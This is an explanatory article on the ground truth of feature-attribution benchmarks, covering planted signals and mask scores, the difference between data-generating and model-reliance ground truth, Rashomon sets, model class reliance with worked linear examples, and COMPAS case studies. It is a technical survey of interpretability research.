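# Rashomon sets, underspecification and the ground truth of feature-attribution benchmarks

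## Two meanings of a correct attribution

Feature attribution methods explain individual outputs of a machine-learning model. They take a trained model and one input, and score each input feature (each pixel of an image or column of a table) by how much it contributed to the model's prediction. For an image, the scores form a heatmap in which the brightest pixels have the highest scores. Two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, alter parts of the input and track how the output changes. Others, such as Integrated Gradients, use the derivatives of the output with respect to the input.

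One use of attributions is to catch a model that reaches the right answer for a bad reason. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) describe a network that learns to detect cancer from X-rays supplied by a general hospital and a specialised cancer centre. The cancer centre's images contain far more cancers and carry a small timestamp in the top-left corner. The network could learn to use the timestamp instead of the tissue. If it has, a good heatmap should be bright in that corner, and a doctor who sees it would know not to trust the network on images from elsewhere.

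All of this assumes that the attribution is faithful, meaning that it correctly reports what the model relies on. Faithfulness is hard to check. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) points out that attribution methods often contradict one another about the same model, and a natural dataset doesn't come with correct attributions to compare them with. Asking people whether a heatmap looks sensible doesn't settle the matter either, because a person and a network can reach the same answer in different ways.

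Many benchmark designers therefore define the ground truth themselves. They build a dataset around a signal they choose, train a model on it, and score each attribution by how well it identifies that signal. But if other features also predict the label, equally accurate models can rely on different features, and the ground truth may describe a model other than the one being tested.

### Planted signals, masks and mask scores

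In the simplest of the *XAI-TRIS* benchmarks (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023), every image is a 64-by-64 square of grey noise with one shape blended into it. Images of class 0 have a T-shaped block near the top left, and images of class 1 have an L-shaped block near the bottom right. The shape is the planted signal, a feature added to the data to predict the label. The mask, the set of input positions defined as relevant, contains the pixels of both shapes for every image, although each image shows only one. Clark and colleagues include the empty position because a missing T is as informative to a classifier as a visible L.

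*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) provides a more realistic example. The network has to answer questions about computer-rendered scenes with 3 to 10 solid objects on a plain grey surface. For the question "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", the mask consists of that sphere's pixels. Because the background has the same colour in every image, Arras and colleagues assume that the relevant information lies on the objects.

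A mask score is any measure of how well an attribution matches the mask. The most common one is the share of absolute attribution that falls inside it. Zhou and colleagues write it as

$$\text{Attr\%}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{D} |s_i|}$$

where $s_i$ is the score of feature $i$, $D$ is the number of features in the input, and $F$ is the region of interest, which in a benchmark of this kind is the mask. Suppose an image had only four pixels, with scores 6, −2, 1 and 1, and the mask contained the first two. The share would be 8/10, or 0.8. The absolute values mean that strong evidence against a class counts as much as strong evidence for it.

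The same ratio has several names. Arras and colleagues call it relevance mass accuracy, and compute it after pooling each pixel's colour channels into a single non-negative value. Clark and colleagues call their version importance mass accuracy.

A raw share is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the mask, because an attribution that spreads its scores evenly over the image gets a share equal to the mask's fraction of the image. In the T-and-L dataset, the two shapes cover 512 of 4,096 pixels (a little more after the designers blur their edges), so an even spread scores about 0.125.

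The ratio does not require the attribution to cover the mask, so a map with all its weight on a single pixel of the sphere scores a perfect 1. Arras and colleagues wanted this, because a trained classifier might rely on only part of an object. Other mask scores are stricter. Relevance rank accuracy, also from Arras and colleagues, is the fraction of the $K$ highest-scoring pixels that lie inside the mask, where $K$ is the number of pixels in the mask.

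### A fact about the data or a fact about the model

"Ground truth" can refer to two different things in these benchmarks. Generating-process ground truth is the set of features that determine or predict the label by the dataset's design. It exists before anyone trains a model and is the same for every model trained on that dataset. Model-reliance ground truth is the set of features that the tested model's predictions depend on, which can differ between two models trained on the same dataset.

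In the X-ray example, the timestamp predicts cancer whatever the network does, so it is part of the generating-process ground truth. But a faithful heatmap should highlight the timestamp only if the network uses it. Zhou and colleagues note that a network might instead rely exclusively on genuine medical features, as doctors do.

A mask records the first kind of truth, and some designers intend it to. Clark and colleagues count a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the label or tied to it by the construction of the data. Attribution to any other feature is a false positive, however much the model depends on that feature. Their example is a patch of background that reveals the general lighting of a photograph. The patch carries no information about which object is present, but a model can use it to correct the object's brightness and so recognise the object better.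 Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

*XAI-TRIS* also acknowledges the opposite case, in which a model might use only a subset of the mask, and says this "must be considered equally correct". It uses scores chosen to penalize omissions lightly and attributions outside the mask heavily. The benchmark therefore tests whether a method points at features related to the label, which is different from testing faithfulness.

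*AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) states that reading a mask score as a measure of faithfulness assumes the model learns to use "all and only these designed features". The assumption fails if the model depends on something outside the mask or on only part of what is inside it.

Designers usually cite accuracy as evidence that the model learned the planted signal, since the signal predicts the label and the model predicts the label nearly perfectly. Zhang and colleagues object with a dataset of squares and circles. A network could tell them apart without error by using the entire square, its straight sides, or just its corners, so its accuracy doesn't show which of these it uses. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) makes the same objection for models that take networks of nodes and links as input. It warns that a trained model may have picked up one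 of several available rationales or an entirely different one, and that scoring an explanation against the planted rationale is then incorrect.

### The two-object experiment

Zhang and colleagues also show that the premise fails in an actual network. Their dataset has two classes, with one training image each. The class 0 image has a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one at the top-left edge. The class 1 image has a round object in the centre and another at the lower-right edge. Either object in an image is enough to identify its class, and the designed ground truth includes both.

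They trained a network on these two images until it classified both correctly. Then they split each image into two, one with only the central object and one with only the object at the edge, and ran the trained network on all four.

| Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Both objects (the training images) | 100% |
| Edge object alone | 100% |
| Centre object alone | 50% |

With two classes, guessing would give 50%. There are only two centre-only images, so a score of 50% means that the network got one right and one wrong by giving the same answer to a rectangle and a round object. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it had learned to rely on the edge objects and had ignored the central ones completely.

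The evidence supports a slightly weaker claim than that, namely that the edge object is sufficient for this network and the central object is not. Measuring accuracy would miss any small effect of the central object on the output that didn't change the predicted class. The weaker claim still refutes the premise, because the network has perfect accuracy on data with a known signal, yet half of that signal does not do for the network what the designers supposed.

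The experiment used one image per class and no held-out images, so it shows that the mismatch can happen, but not how often it happens in other datasets. The design may also have made the mismatch more likely. The central objects differ only in shape, while the edge objects differ in both shape and position, so a network could separate the classes by detecting which corner contains an object. Zhang and colleagues do not test this explanation, but their result holds whether or not it is correct.

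Zhou and colleagues got a related result with a more natural dataset, taken from an earlier benchmark that combined pictures of dogs and birds with backgrounds that perfectly matched the class. The benchmark's designers observed that their model was highly accurate on the backgrounds alone, and concluded that a correct attribution should highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the same data and found that it reached high accuracy on the background alone, on the animal alone, and on both together. The designers' test had shown that the background was sufficient, but not that the model ignored the animal. Their error was the reverse of the one in the two-object case, because they left out of the ground truth a feature that a model could use.

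Both datasets contain redundant features, which carry the same information about the label, so a model can use one in place of another with little or no loss of accuracy. A Rashomon set is the set of all models that perform about as well as the best one. Underspecification means that the data and the training procedure do not determine which of these models training produces.

The term "Rashomon" comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which several witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same killing. The statistician Leo Breiman borrowed it in his 2001 essay *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* to describe how many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Zhang and colleagues restate his point in terms of inputs, noting that equally accurate models of the same type can use different information. On the two-object images, training happened to produce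 a model that uses the edge, but a model that uses the centre, or both, would also have scored 100%.

### Both readings are in current use

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, May 2026), a benchmark paper, openly relies on the premise. It covers class activation maps (which it expands as "class attribution maps"), heatmap methods that use the internal activations of an image classifier. Domeniconi and colleagues recognize that explanations depend on the model. If every X-ray with a tumour also had a small cross at the bottom, they write, a model would learn to use the cross, and a user would wrongly dismiss a heatmap that correctly highlighted it. They consider a ground-truth explanation ill-defined for natural images for this reason.

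Domeniconi and colleagues address this with a synthetic dataset on which they expect the two kinds of truth to agree. It contains six classes of geometric shape (circles, squares and triangles, each filled or empty), with random colour, size, rotation and position, on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. All six classes share the same backgrounds, and the test backgrounds differ from the training ones. The networks reach around 99% test accuracy. Under these conditions, they say, "we can reasonably assume" that the model's decision regions align with the mask. They report no separate test of which pixels the networks depend on in this dataset.

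Their design gives considerable support to the "only" half of the premise. The background carries no information about the class, so an accuracy of 99% on unseen backgrounds can't come from the background. A network could still use pixels outside the object, though, because those just outside a triangle help to show that it is a triangle. Arras and colleagues let objects stand close together and overlap, partly to keep a network from recognising shapes by the empty space around them.

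The "all" half gets no such protection. A network might recognise a filled square from one corner and a patch of its interior, and the mask covers the entire square. Whether this matters depends on the mask score, and Domeniconi and colleagues use one that is sensitive to it. They take the cosine similarity between the attribution map $L$ and the mask $L_{GT}$:

$$\text{sim}(L, L_{GT}) = \frac{L \cdot L_{GT}}{\|L\| \, \|L_{GT}\|}$$

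Suppose the network depends only on a fraction $q$ of the mask's $n$ pixels, and equally on each of them, and that a faithful attribution gives these pixels a score of 1 and every other pixel 0. The numerator is $qn$ and the denominator is $\sqrt{qn} \cdot \sqrt{n}$, so the similarity is $\sqrt{q}$. A faithful map for a network that uses a quarter of each shape would score 0.5, while a map that filled in the whole shape would score 1 even though it would be wrong about the network. But the share of absolute attribution would be 1 for both maps.

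Domeniconi and colleagues also use the dataset to judge other evaluation measures, so this question affects more than the scores of a few heatmaps. They propose a new measure, ARCC, which needs no mask, and support it by showing that it correlates better with the cosine similarity than its rivals do. If the networks use only parts of the shapes, that ranking reflects how well the measures agree with the mask, not with the networks. They ran a second comparison on FunnyBirds, a dataset of synthetic birds whose reference score comes partly from removing pieces of the bird and recording how the model's output changes. There, ARCC and its closest rival were statistically indistinguishable. The two comparisons use different images and different kinds of ground truth, so it is unclear which difference explains the results.

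Other work from 2026 uses both meanings. *IMEX Interaction-Based Model Explanation* (2026) scores explanations against a table of whether the data generator's rules connect each feature to each target, and presents the table as the "true underlying explanatory structure". *ShapBPT* (2026) warns that a classifier may be using partial details or weak correlations, in which case the mask is not faithful to the classifier. It therefore repeats one experiment with the trained network replaced by an ideal function that outputs the fraction of the mask's pixels that are present. The two kinds of ground truth coincide by definition for that function.

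*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) separates the two meanings by running every synthetic test twice. In the first run, the formula that generated the data serves as the model, so any error must come from the explanation method. In the second run, the method explains models fitted to noisy samples of the same data, including a random forest and a neural network. Its measured errors then also include the fitted models' own errors, such as interactions between features that are in the model but not in the formula.

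Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti draw the distinction most clearly in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (September 2026). They separate ground truth about the data-generating process from ground truth about the model's behaviour, and choose the second. By their definition, a correct explanation names the features that influence the prediction, even when the model relies on spurious correlations that its makers would rather it did not use. They obtain this ground truth by altering parts of the input and measuring the change in the model's output.

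The choice between the two meanings affects whether the model must be accurate. Domeniconi and colleagues need their networks' 99% accuracy because it is their main evidence that the networks use the shapes at all. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues test three models, one of which, a time-series classifier, reaches an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) of only 0.63. They keep it because, they argue, their procedure measures the importance of each part of the input independently of the model's accuracy, so the correct attribution is well defined even for an imperfect model.

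## Rashomon sets and model class reliance

The two-object network shows that a model can be accurate without relying on the whole mask, but it is only one network. To judge a benchmark, a designer would want to know the range of reliance on the planted signal across all models accurate enough to use. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) define this range in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* and show how to compute it for some kinds of model.

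### From one model's reliance to a range

Fisher and colleagues divide the input into two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and ask how much models rely on $X_1$ to predict the label $Y$. Either part can contain many features. In an image benchmark, $X_1$ could be all the pixels in the mask and $X_2$ all the pixels outside it.

A loss function $L$ measures how wrong a prediction is, for example by the squared difference between the prediction and the label. The ordinary expected loss of a model $f$ is

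$$e_{\text{orig}}(f) = \mathbb{E}\,L\{f, (Y, X_1, X_2)\}$$

The ε-Rashomon set contains every model in a chosen class $\mathcal{F}$ (such as all linear models) whose expected loss exceeds that of a reference model $f_{\text{ref}}$ by at most ε:

$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon) = \{f \in \mathcal{F} \mid e_{\text{orig}}(f) - e_{\text{orig}}(f_{\text{ref}}) \le \epsilon\}$$

The reference can be a rule that people already use, such as a hospital's flowchart for predicting the severity of injuries, or a model trained on separate data. Analysts don't know which model in the class is best, so they can't use it as the reference, though it would be a natural choice. Using a worse reference can add models to the set, but the set still contains every model in the set around the best one.

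To measure how much a single model relies on $X_1$, take two independent observations, $a$ and $b$. Give the model the $X_2$ of $b$ together with the $X_1$ of $a$, and compare its prediction with the label of $b$. The average loss over such pairs is the switched loss:

$$e_{\text{switch}}(f) = \mathbb{E}\,L\{f, (Y, X_1', X_2)\}$$

Here $X_1'$ comes from observation $a$, while $Y$ and $X_2$ come from observation $b$. Switching leaves the overall distribution of $X_1$ unchanged but removes its connection to the label. For images, it would mean pasting the mask region of one random image into another. Model reliance (MR) is the ratio of the two losses:

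$$MR(f) = \frac{e_{\text{switch}}(f)}{e_{\text{orig}}(f)}$$

A model reliance of 1 means scrambling $X_1$ does not change the loss, and 2 means it doubles the loss. Values below 1 can occur, for instance when $X_1$ raises a model's prediction although it indicates a low label. In many such cases the class also contains a model that predicts at least as well and has a reliance of exactly 1, so Fisher and colleagues limit the ranges they report to values of at least 1.

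Model class reliance (MCR) is the lowest and highest model reliance in the Rashomon set:

$$MCR_-(\epsilon) = \min_{f \in \mathcal{R}(\epsilon)} MR(f), \qquad MCR_+(\epsilon) = \max_{f \in \mathcal{R}(\epsilon)} MR(f)$$

The ratio is undefined when the ordinary loss is zero. This matters for benchmarks, where networks often classify every test image correctly. Fisher and colleagues mention the difference $e_{\text{switch}}(f) - e_{\text{orig}}(f)$ as an alternative. It avoids this problem, and many of their results carry over to it.

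### When another feature is an exact copy

A small linear example shows how wide the range can be. Let $Y = X_1 + \text{noise}$, where $X_1$ has variance 1 and the noise is independent of $X_1$ and has mean 0 and variance 0.25. Suppose $X_2$ is an exact copy of $X_1$. If the designer planted $X_1$, the mask includes $X_1$ but not $X_2$.

For any value of $a$, the model $f_a = aX_1 + (1-a)X_2$ predicts $X_1$, because the two features are equal. Its expected squared error is therefore the noise variance, 0.25. No model can do better, so all of these models belong to the Rashomon set even at ε = 0.

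To find the switched loss, replace $X_1$ in the model's input with an independent draw $X_1'$. The prediction becomes $aX_1' + (1-a)X_1$, and the error is $a(X_1 - X_1')$ plus the noise. The difference between two independent draws with variance 1 has variance 2, so

$$e_{\text{switch}}(f_a) = 2a^2 + 0.25, \qquad MR(f_a) = \frac{2a^2 + 0.25}{0.25} = 1 + 8a^2$$

By symmetry, the model's reliance on $X_2$ is $1 + 8(1-a)^2$.

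| $a$ | Model | Ordinary loss | Switched loss for $X_1$ | MR on $X_1$ | MR on $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $X_2$ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.5 | Average of both | 0.25 | 0.75 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | $X_1$ | 0.25 | 2.25 | 9 | 1 |
| 2 | $2X_1 - X_2$ | 0.25 | 8.25 | 33 | 9 |

A general formula from Fisher and colleagues confirms the result. For a linear model with weights $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ and squared-error loss, they show that

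$$MR(f_\beta) = 1 + \frac{2}{e_{\text{orig}}(f_\beta)}\{\text{Cov}(Y, X_1)\beta_1 - \beta_2\,\text{Cov}(X_2, X_1)\beta_1\}$$

Both covariances are 1 here, so the expression in braces is $a - (1-a)a = a^2$, and $2/0.25$ is 8.

Since $a$ can be any number, the range has no upper limit unless the model class restricts the coefficients. If neither weight can be negative, $a$ lies between 0 and 1 and the range is 1 to 9.

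These models make identical predictions whenever $X_1$ and $X_2$ are equal, as they always are here, and differ only on the mixed inputs that switching creates. The difference matters if the copy might one day stop matching the original, as a hospital's timestamp might stop matching the diagnosis. It also matters for attribution methods. The derivative of $f_a$ with respect to $X_1$ is $a$, so a method that reports derivatives would give the two features scores of $a$ and $1-a$.

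Fisher and colleagues also define a conditional version of model reliance that avoids impossible inputs. It switches $X_1$ only between observations with the same $X_2$, so it measures reliance on information that only $X_1$ supplies. If $X_2$ is an exact copy of $X_1$, observations with the same $X_2$ also have the same $X_1$, and switching changes nothing. Conditional reliance on $X_1$ is then 1 for every $f_a$, including the model that uses only $X_1$. This measure is the right one for whether $X_1$ adds information, but it can't show which of two identical features a model uses.

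### When the other feature is only similar

Most substitutes are imperfect. Suppose that both features have mean 0 and variance 1, that their correlation is $\rho$, and that $X_2$ is independent of the noise. Take the best linear model, which is simply $X_1$ with a loss of 0.25, as the reference. A linear model that ignores $X_1$ has the form $bX_2$, and its loss is

$$\mathbb{E}(Y - bX_2)^2 = 1.25 - 2b\rho + b^2$$

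This is smallest at $b = \rho$, where it equals $1.25 - \rho^2$. The excess over the reference is $1 - \rho^2$, so a linear model that ignores $X_1$ enters the Rashomon set once

$$\epsilon \ge 1 - \rho^2$$

The threshold is 0.0975 at $\rho = 0.95$ and 0.0199 at $\rho = 0.99$, or 39% and 8% of the best model's loss. In their examples, Fisher and colleagues set the tolerance at about 10% of the loss, which would be 0.025 here. At that tolerance, a feature with correlation 0.99 can replace the planted one completely, but one with correlation 0.95 cannot.

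At this tolerance, the formula for linear models gives a reliance on $X_1$ from about 2.9 to about 17 when $\rho = 0.95$, and from 1 to about 33 when $\rho = 0.99$, if the lower end is again cut off at 1. The best model has a reliance of 9 in both cases, so we can't tell from it how widely reliance varies among the other models.

Less noise makes imperfect substitutes easier to exclude. If the noise variance were 0.025 instead of 0.25, a 10% tolerance would be 0.0025, and $X_2$ would need a correlation of about 0.999 with $X_1$ to replace it. Near-perfect accuracy in a benchmark is therefore useful evidence against rough substitutes, although an exact copy of $X_1$ could replace it at any noise level.

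### Reading the range as a benchmark designer

If $MCR_-$ for the planted feature is low, at least one good model hardly uses the feature, so a faithful attribution for that model would get a poor mask score. If $MCR_-$ is high, every good model in the class must use the feature. If $MCR_+$ is low, no good model relies on the feature much, and the mask would be wrong for all of them.

The range does not depend on the training algorithm, so it gives a stronger guarantee than a test of a few trained models but does not show which model in the set training returns. A low $MCR_-$ means that a mismatch is possible, but it may still be rare in practice.

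The designer also has to choose the right group of pixels. In the two-object dataset, every accurate model probably relies on the two objects as a group, because the rest of the image carries little or no information about the class. The $MCR_-$ for the whole mask would then be high, even though Zhang and colleagues' network needed only the edge object.

To support the claim that models use "all and only" the designed features, the designer would need more than one range. A high $MCR_-$ for each separate part of the mask would show that every good model uses every part. An $MCR_+$ close to 1 for the pixels outside the mask would show that no good model relies on them.

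### Estimating reliance and its range from data

In practice the designer has a sample of $n$ observations instead of the full distribution. The average loss on the sample estimates $e_{\text{orig}}$. For the switched loss, Fisher and colleagues combine the $X_1$ of each observation with the label and $X_2$ of every other observation:

$$\hat{e}_{\text{switch}}(f) = \sum_{i \ne j} \frac{L\{f, (y_j, x_{1,i}, x_{2,j})\}}{n(n-1)}$$

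With 1,000 observations, this requires 999,000 combinations. Another estimator needs less computation. It splits the sample in half, pairs observations across the halves and swaps their $X_1$ values. Both estimators are unbiased for a fixed model. Empirical model reliance is the ratio of the estimated losses. Breiman's older importance measure for random forests (models that combine many decision trees) is similar but shuffles the feature once at random.

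The range is harder to estimate because it requires the extremes over every model in the set. Fisher and colleagues turn the search into a series of training problems. For the lower end, they choose a number $\gamma$ and find the smallest value $h$ that $\gamma\hat{e}_{\text{orig}}(f) + \hat{e}_{\text{switch}}(f)$ takes over the model class. Every model's switched loss is then at least $h - \gamma\hat{e}_{\text{orig}}(f)$. If $h$ is not negative, dividing by the ordinary loss shows that any model with $\hat{e}_{\text{orig}}(f) \le \epsilon_{\text{abs}}$ satisfies

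$$\widehat{MR}(f) \ge \frac{h}{\epsilon_{\text{abs}}} - \gamma$$

Here $\epsilon_{\text{abs}}$ is the highest loss that the set allows. A binary search over $\gamma$ then finds the tightest bound.

When $\gamma$ is zero or positive, finding $h$ is ordinary training on an enlarged dataset of real and switched observations. The upper end requires a negative weight on the switched loss, so the model has to do well on real data and badly on switched data, which is often a much harder optimisation problem. With squared-error loss, both ends are tractable for linear models and for kernel models, which predict from an input's similarity to a list of reference points.

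An estimated range can be too narrow for two reasons. The model with the highest true reliance might do slightly worse than expected on the sample and fall outside the estimated set. Or it might stay in the set while the sample understates its reliance. Theorem 4 of Fisher and colleagues corrects for both errors. With probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$MCR_+(\epsilon) \le \widehat{MCR}_+(\epsilon_{\text{out}}) + Q_{\text{out}}, \qquad \epsilon_{\text{out}} = \epsilon + 2B_{\text{ref}}\sqrt{\frac{\log(3/\delta)}{2n}}$$

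The larger tolerance $\epsilon_{\text{out}}$ keeps the extreme model in the estimated set. In its formula, $B_{\text{ref}}$ limits how far the losses of that model and the reference can differ on one observation. The term $Q_{\text{out}}$ allows for error in the reliance estimate:

$$Q_{\text{out}} = \frac{B_{\text{switch}}}{b_{\text{orig}}} - \frac{B_{\text{switch}} - B_{\text{ind}}\sqrt{\log(6/\delta)/n}}{b_{\text{orig}} + B_{\text{ind}}\sqrt{\log(6/\delta)/(2n)}}$$

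where $B_{\text{ind}}$ is the largest possible loss on one observation, $B_{\text{switch}}$ is the largest possible switched loss on the sample and $b_{\text{orig}}$ is the smallest possible ordinary loss on the sample. A matching bound for the lower end subtracts $Q_{\text{out}}$. As $n$ grows, $\epsilon_{\text{out}}$ approaches ε and $Q_{\text{out}}$ approaches zero.

The corrections are large at ordinary sample sizes. Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, which makes all three upper limits 1, and the extreme model always gets at least 10% of the sample wrong. With 10,000 observations and $\delta = 0.05$, the tolerance grows by about 0.029, more than a quarter of the minimum loss of 0.1, and $Q_{\text{out}}$ is about 1.5. An estimated upper end of 1.5 would therefore become at least 3.

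Fisher and colleagues call the intervals "impractically large" and attribute this to their weak assumptions. The theorem requires little more than bounded losses, so it has to cover very unfavourable distributions. They use it only to argue that the estimated range is sensible. A second theorem covers the opposite error, in which the range is too wide because some models have overfitted the sample. This theorem requires a limit on the complexity of the model class.

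To get intervals narrow enough to be useful, they use the bootstrap, which repeats the estimate on many random resamples of the data. Each interval runs from the 2.5th percentile of the resulting ranges' lower ends to the 97.5th percentile of their upper ends. In each of their simulated scenarios, at least 95.9% of these intervals contained the true range.

### Race, sex and the COMPAS score

Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Its maker keeps the model secret, so outsiders can't scramble its inputs. But a public dataset from Broward County, Florida, lists the scores COMPAS gave defendants. Fisher and colleagues trained other models to predict these scores from five facts about each person, and asked how much a good imitation of COMPAS could rely on race and sex.

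The analysis used data on 3,373 defendants, 500 to choose the model class and train the reference model and the other 2,873 to estimate reliance. The models were kernel regressions, and the tolerance was 10% of the cross-validated loss.

| | Race and sex | Age, number of prior offences and felony charge |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance of the reference model | 1.09 | 2.78 |
| Estimated MCR | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.77 to 3.61 |
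| 95% bootstrap interval | 1.00 to 1.73 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

Some good imitations of COMPAS do not use race or sex, and scrambling both raises the loss of a good imitation by at most 56%. Every good imitation relies on the other three features. The estimated ranges of reliance for the two groups of features do not overlap, though their bootstrap intervals overlap slightly. A single model could not support these conclusions because the reference model's reliance of 1.09 does not limit the reliance of other models.

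Extending the result to COMPAS itself requires two assumptions that the data can't confirm. The first is that the model class contains a good imitation of COMPAS that relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does, including through related variables missing from the dataset. The second is that the class contains a good imitation that matches COMPAS's reliance on the other group of variables. Under these assumptions, Fisher and colleagues conclude that race and sex play somewhere between no role and a modest one in COMPAS.

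Regularisation, which limits the size of a model's coefficients, sets the upper end of the range at 3.61. No model in this class can exceed that value, however badly it predicts, so COMPAS could rely on age, prior offences and felony charge more than the range suggests. The linear example has the same weakness, because the limit on the coefficients also determines its upper end.

### Variable importance clouds

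Separate ranges do not show which combinations of reliance can occur in a single model. In the exact-copy example with non-negative weights, reliance runs from 1 to 9 for each feature. No good model can have a reliance of 1 on both, because a model that ignored both features could not predict the label. The two ranges alone do not rule out this combination.

Dong and Rudin (2020), in *Variable Importance Clouds*, keep the features together. For each model in the Rashomon set they record a vector with the model's reliance on every feature. The variable importance cloud is the set of all these vectors:

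$$VIC = \{(mr_1(f), \ldots, mr_p(f)) : f \in \mathcal{R}\}$$

The cloud has one dimension per feature, so they plot it two features at a time. For the exact copy with non-negative weights, the plot at ε = 0 would be a curve from (1, 9) through (3, 3) to (9, 1). A downward slope like this shows that one feature can replace the other, which averaging reliance over the set would hide.

Dong and Rudin define the tolerance as a proportion, so their set contains the models with a loss of at most $(1+\epsilon)$ times the best loss. They draw clouds for linear models with two features that have correlations of 0.4 and 0.5 with the label. The cloud is an ellipse when the two features are uncorrelated, and it becomes more distorted as the correlation between them rises.

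Their settings also show that a substitute does not have to be a near-copy when both features predict the label only weakly. With every variable scaled to variance 1, the best linear model that uses only the second feature has a loss of $1 - 0.5^2 = 0.75$. Its disadvantage depends on how well a model can do with both features:

| Correlation between the features | Best loss with both | Extra loss from ignoring the first |
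|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 | 27% |
| 0.2 | 0.66 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 4% |

Dong and Rudin use a tolerance of 5%, so a model can ignore the first feature and stay in the Rashomon set at a correlation of only 0.5.

They also studied 7,214 defendants from Broward County, this time predicting whether a person reoffended within two years. For each of four features (age, race, prior criminal history and gender), they found good logistic regressions that did not rely on it. However, the joint plots show that a good model that relies less on either race or criminal history has to rely more on the other. When reliance on race was near its maximum of about 1.05, reliance on criminal history lay between 1.025 and 1.075. When reliance on criminal history was near its maximum of about 1.13, reliance on race was lower. The plot of criminal history against age showed no such trade-off.

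Dong and Rudin present this analysis as a response to ProPublica, a news organisation that had found a linear model of COMPAS scores that depended on race and concluded that COMPAS did too. They are right that one model can't support that conclusion. But in their own experiment they predict reoffending rather than the COMPAS score. Fisher and colleagues predict the score itself, so their analysis is closer to ProPublica's question.

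A third dataset contains a feature that every good model relies on. Dong and Rudin predicted whether drivers would accept a coupon for a coffee shop, again with logistic regression. Reliance on whether the person never drinks coffee ranged from 1.19 to 1.31, while both ends of the range for sunny weather were 1.00. An attribution benchmark built on these data could safely include coffee drinking in its mask for this model class, but not sunny weather.

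One feature between these extremes was whether the driver had no urgent destination. Reliance on it ranged from 1.06 to 1.16 and was 1.10 for the ordinary regression. When Dong and Rudin replaced that regression with the good model that relied least on this feature, the loss rose by 3% and reliance on several other features rose slightly to compensate.

### Listing every good model

Linear models form a continuous class, so describing their Rashomon sets requires formulas. Decision trees, which classify an input through a series of yes-or-no questions, are countable when the features are binary, so a computer could in principle list every good tree, calculate its reliance on each feature and find the exact range of reliance for the dataset. The obstacle is the number of candidate trees, which exceeds $9 \times 10^{20}$ with 10 binary features and a depth of at most 4.

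*Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) presents TreeFARMS, an algorithm that lists every tree in the Rashomon set without examining every tree outside it. TreeFARMS scores a tree by its error rate plus a penalty $\lambda$ for each leaf (an endpoint where the tree gives its answer). At each stage of building a tree, it adds up the errors and penalties that the partial tree has already incurred, and assumes that the unfinished parts will make no avoidable errors. If even this optimistic score exceeds the limit for the Rashomon set, the algorithm discards the partial tree and every tree that could grow from it.

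The sets are still enormous. With a leaf penalty of 0.005 and a tolerance of 15%, there are about $10^{12}$ good trees for the COMPAS data. Xin and colleagues used a stricter setting, with a penalty of 0.01 and a tolerance of 5%, to calculate exact reliance ranges for the COMPAS data and a bar-coupon dataset. On the bar data, two features that record how often a person goes to bars had the highest lower and upper ends, so they were the most important features for all good trees. On the COMPAS data, features related to the number of prior offences had high upper ends, which means only that some good trees rely on them heavily.

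Xin and colleagues also checked whether ordinary methods could have found the same trees. They trained trees on many subsets of the data with random forests and two other algorithms, and sampled more trees with a Bayesian method. On the Monk2 test dataset, TreeFARMS found about $10^8$ good trees in 46 seconds. In the same time, the Bayesian method found 488 distinct trees and the others found around 20,000. Most of the trees from these methods were not good enough to belong to the Rashomon set. An analyst who trains many models and sees them agree may therefore have looked at only a tiny part of the set.

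Rule sets, which predict a positive label if an input meets any of their conditions, are harder to list than trees. In *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models*, Ciaperoni, Xiao and Gionis (2024) explain that the additional structure of trees lets an algorithm discard larger groups of candidates at once. They provide a method that lists the full Rashomon set, and methods that estimate its size and draw nearly uniform samples from it. Their experiments explore Rashomon sets of up to $10^8$ rule sets.

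Sampling saves time and memory but is less reliable for model class reliance, which depends on the two most extreme models. A sample can miss an extreme that only a few models reach, which makes the estimated range too narrow. Xin and colleagues found that a 25% sample was usually enough on their data, which they could check because they had the complete set.

### What this leaves for neural networks

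Most of the image benchmarks test neural networks, and Fisher and colleagues left open the problem of computing the range for these models. Their bounds depend on finding the lowest possible value of a weighted loss, which training a network does not guarantee. The later work on trees and rule sets does not help directly, because it relies on those models being countable.

Dong and Rudin come closest with an experiment on 1,572 photographs of cats and dogs. They used VGG16, an existing image network, to extract 512 internal features from each photograph, then sampled 417 good logistic regressions that used 61 of these features. The models differed in which features they relied on. To see how these differences appeared in an image, they took four representative models and, for each one, gradually altered a photograph to raise the model's score for "dog". Two of the models produced something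 like a dog's head in the air above the animal's body, and the other two produced an eye there.

The experiment shows that equally good classifiers can respond differently to the same picture. But only the final step, from VGG16's fixed features to the answer, varied. The result therefore does not give the range of reliance for whole networks, which could also learn different features from the pixels.

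For whole networks, a designer can bound the range of reliance from inside. Any network whose loss on the sample is within the tolerance belongs to the empirical Rashomon set, so its measured reliance lies between $\widehat{MCR}_-$ and $\widehat{MCR}_+$. If a designer trains two such networks and measures reliances of 1.1 and 6 on the mask, then for that sample $\widehat{MCR}_-$ is at most 1.1 and $\widehat{MCR}_+$ is at least 6. The network with 1.1 is enough to show that a network can be accurate without relying much on the mask.

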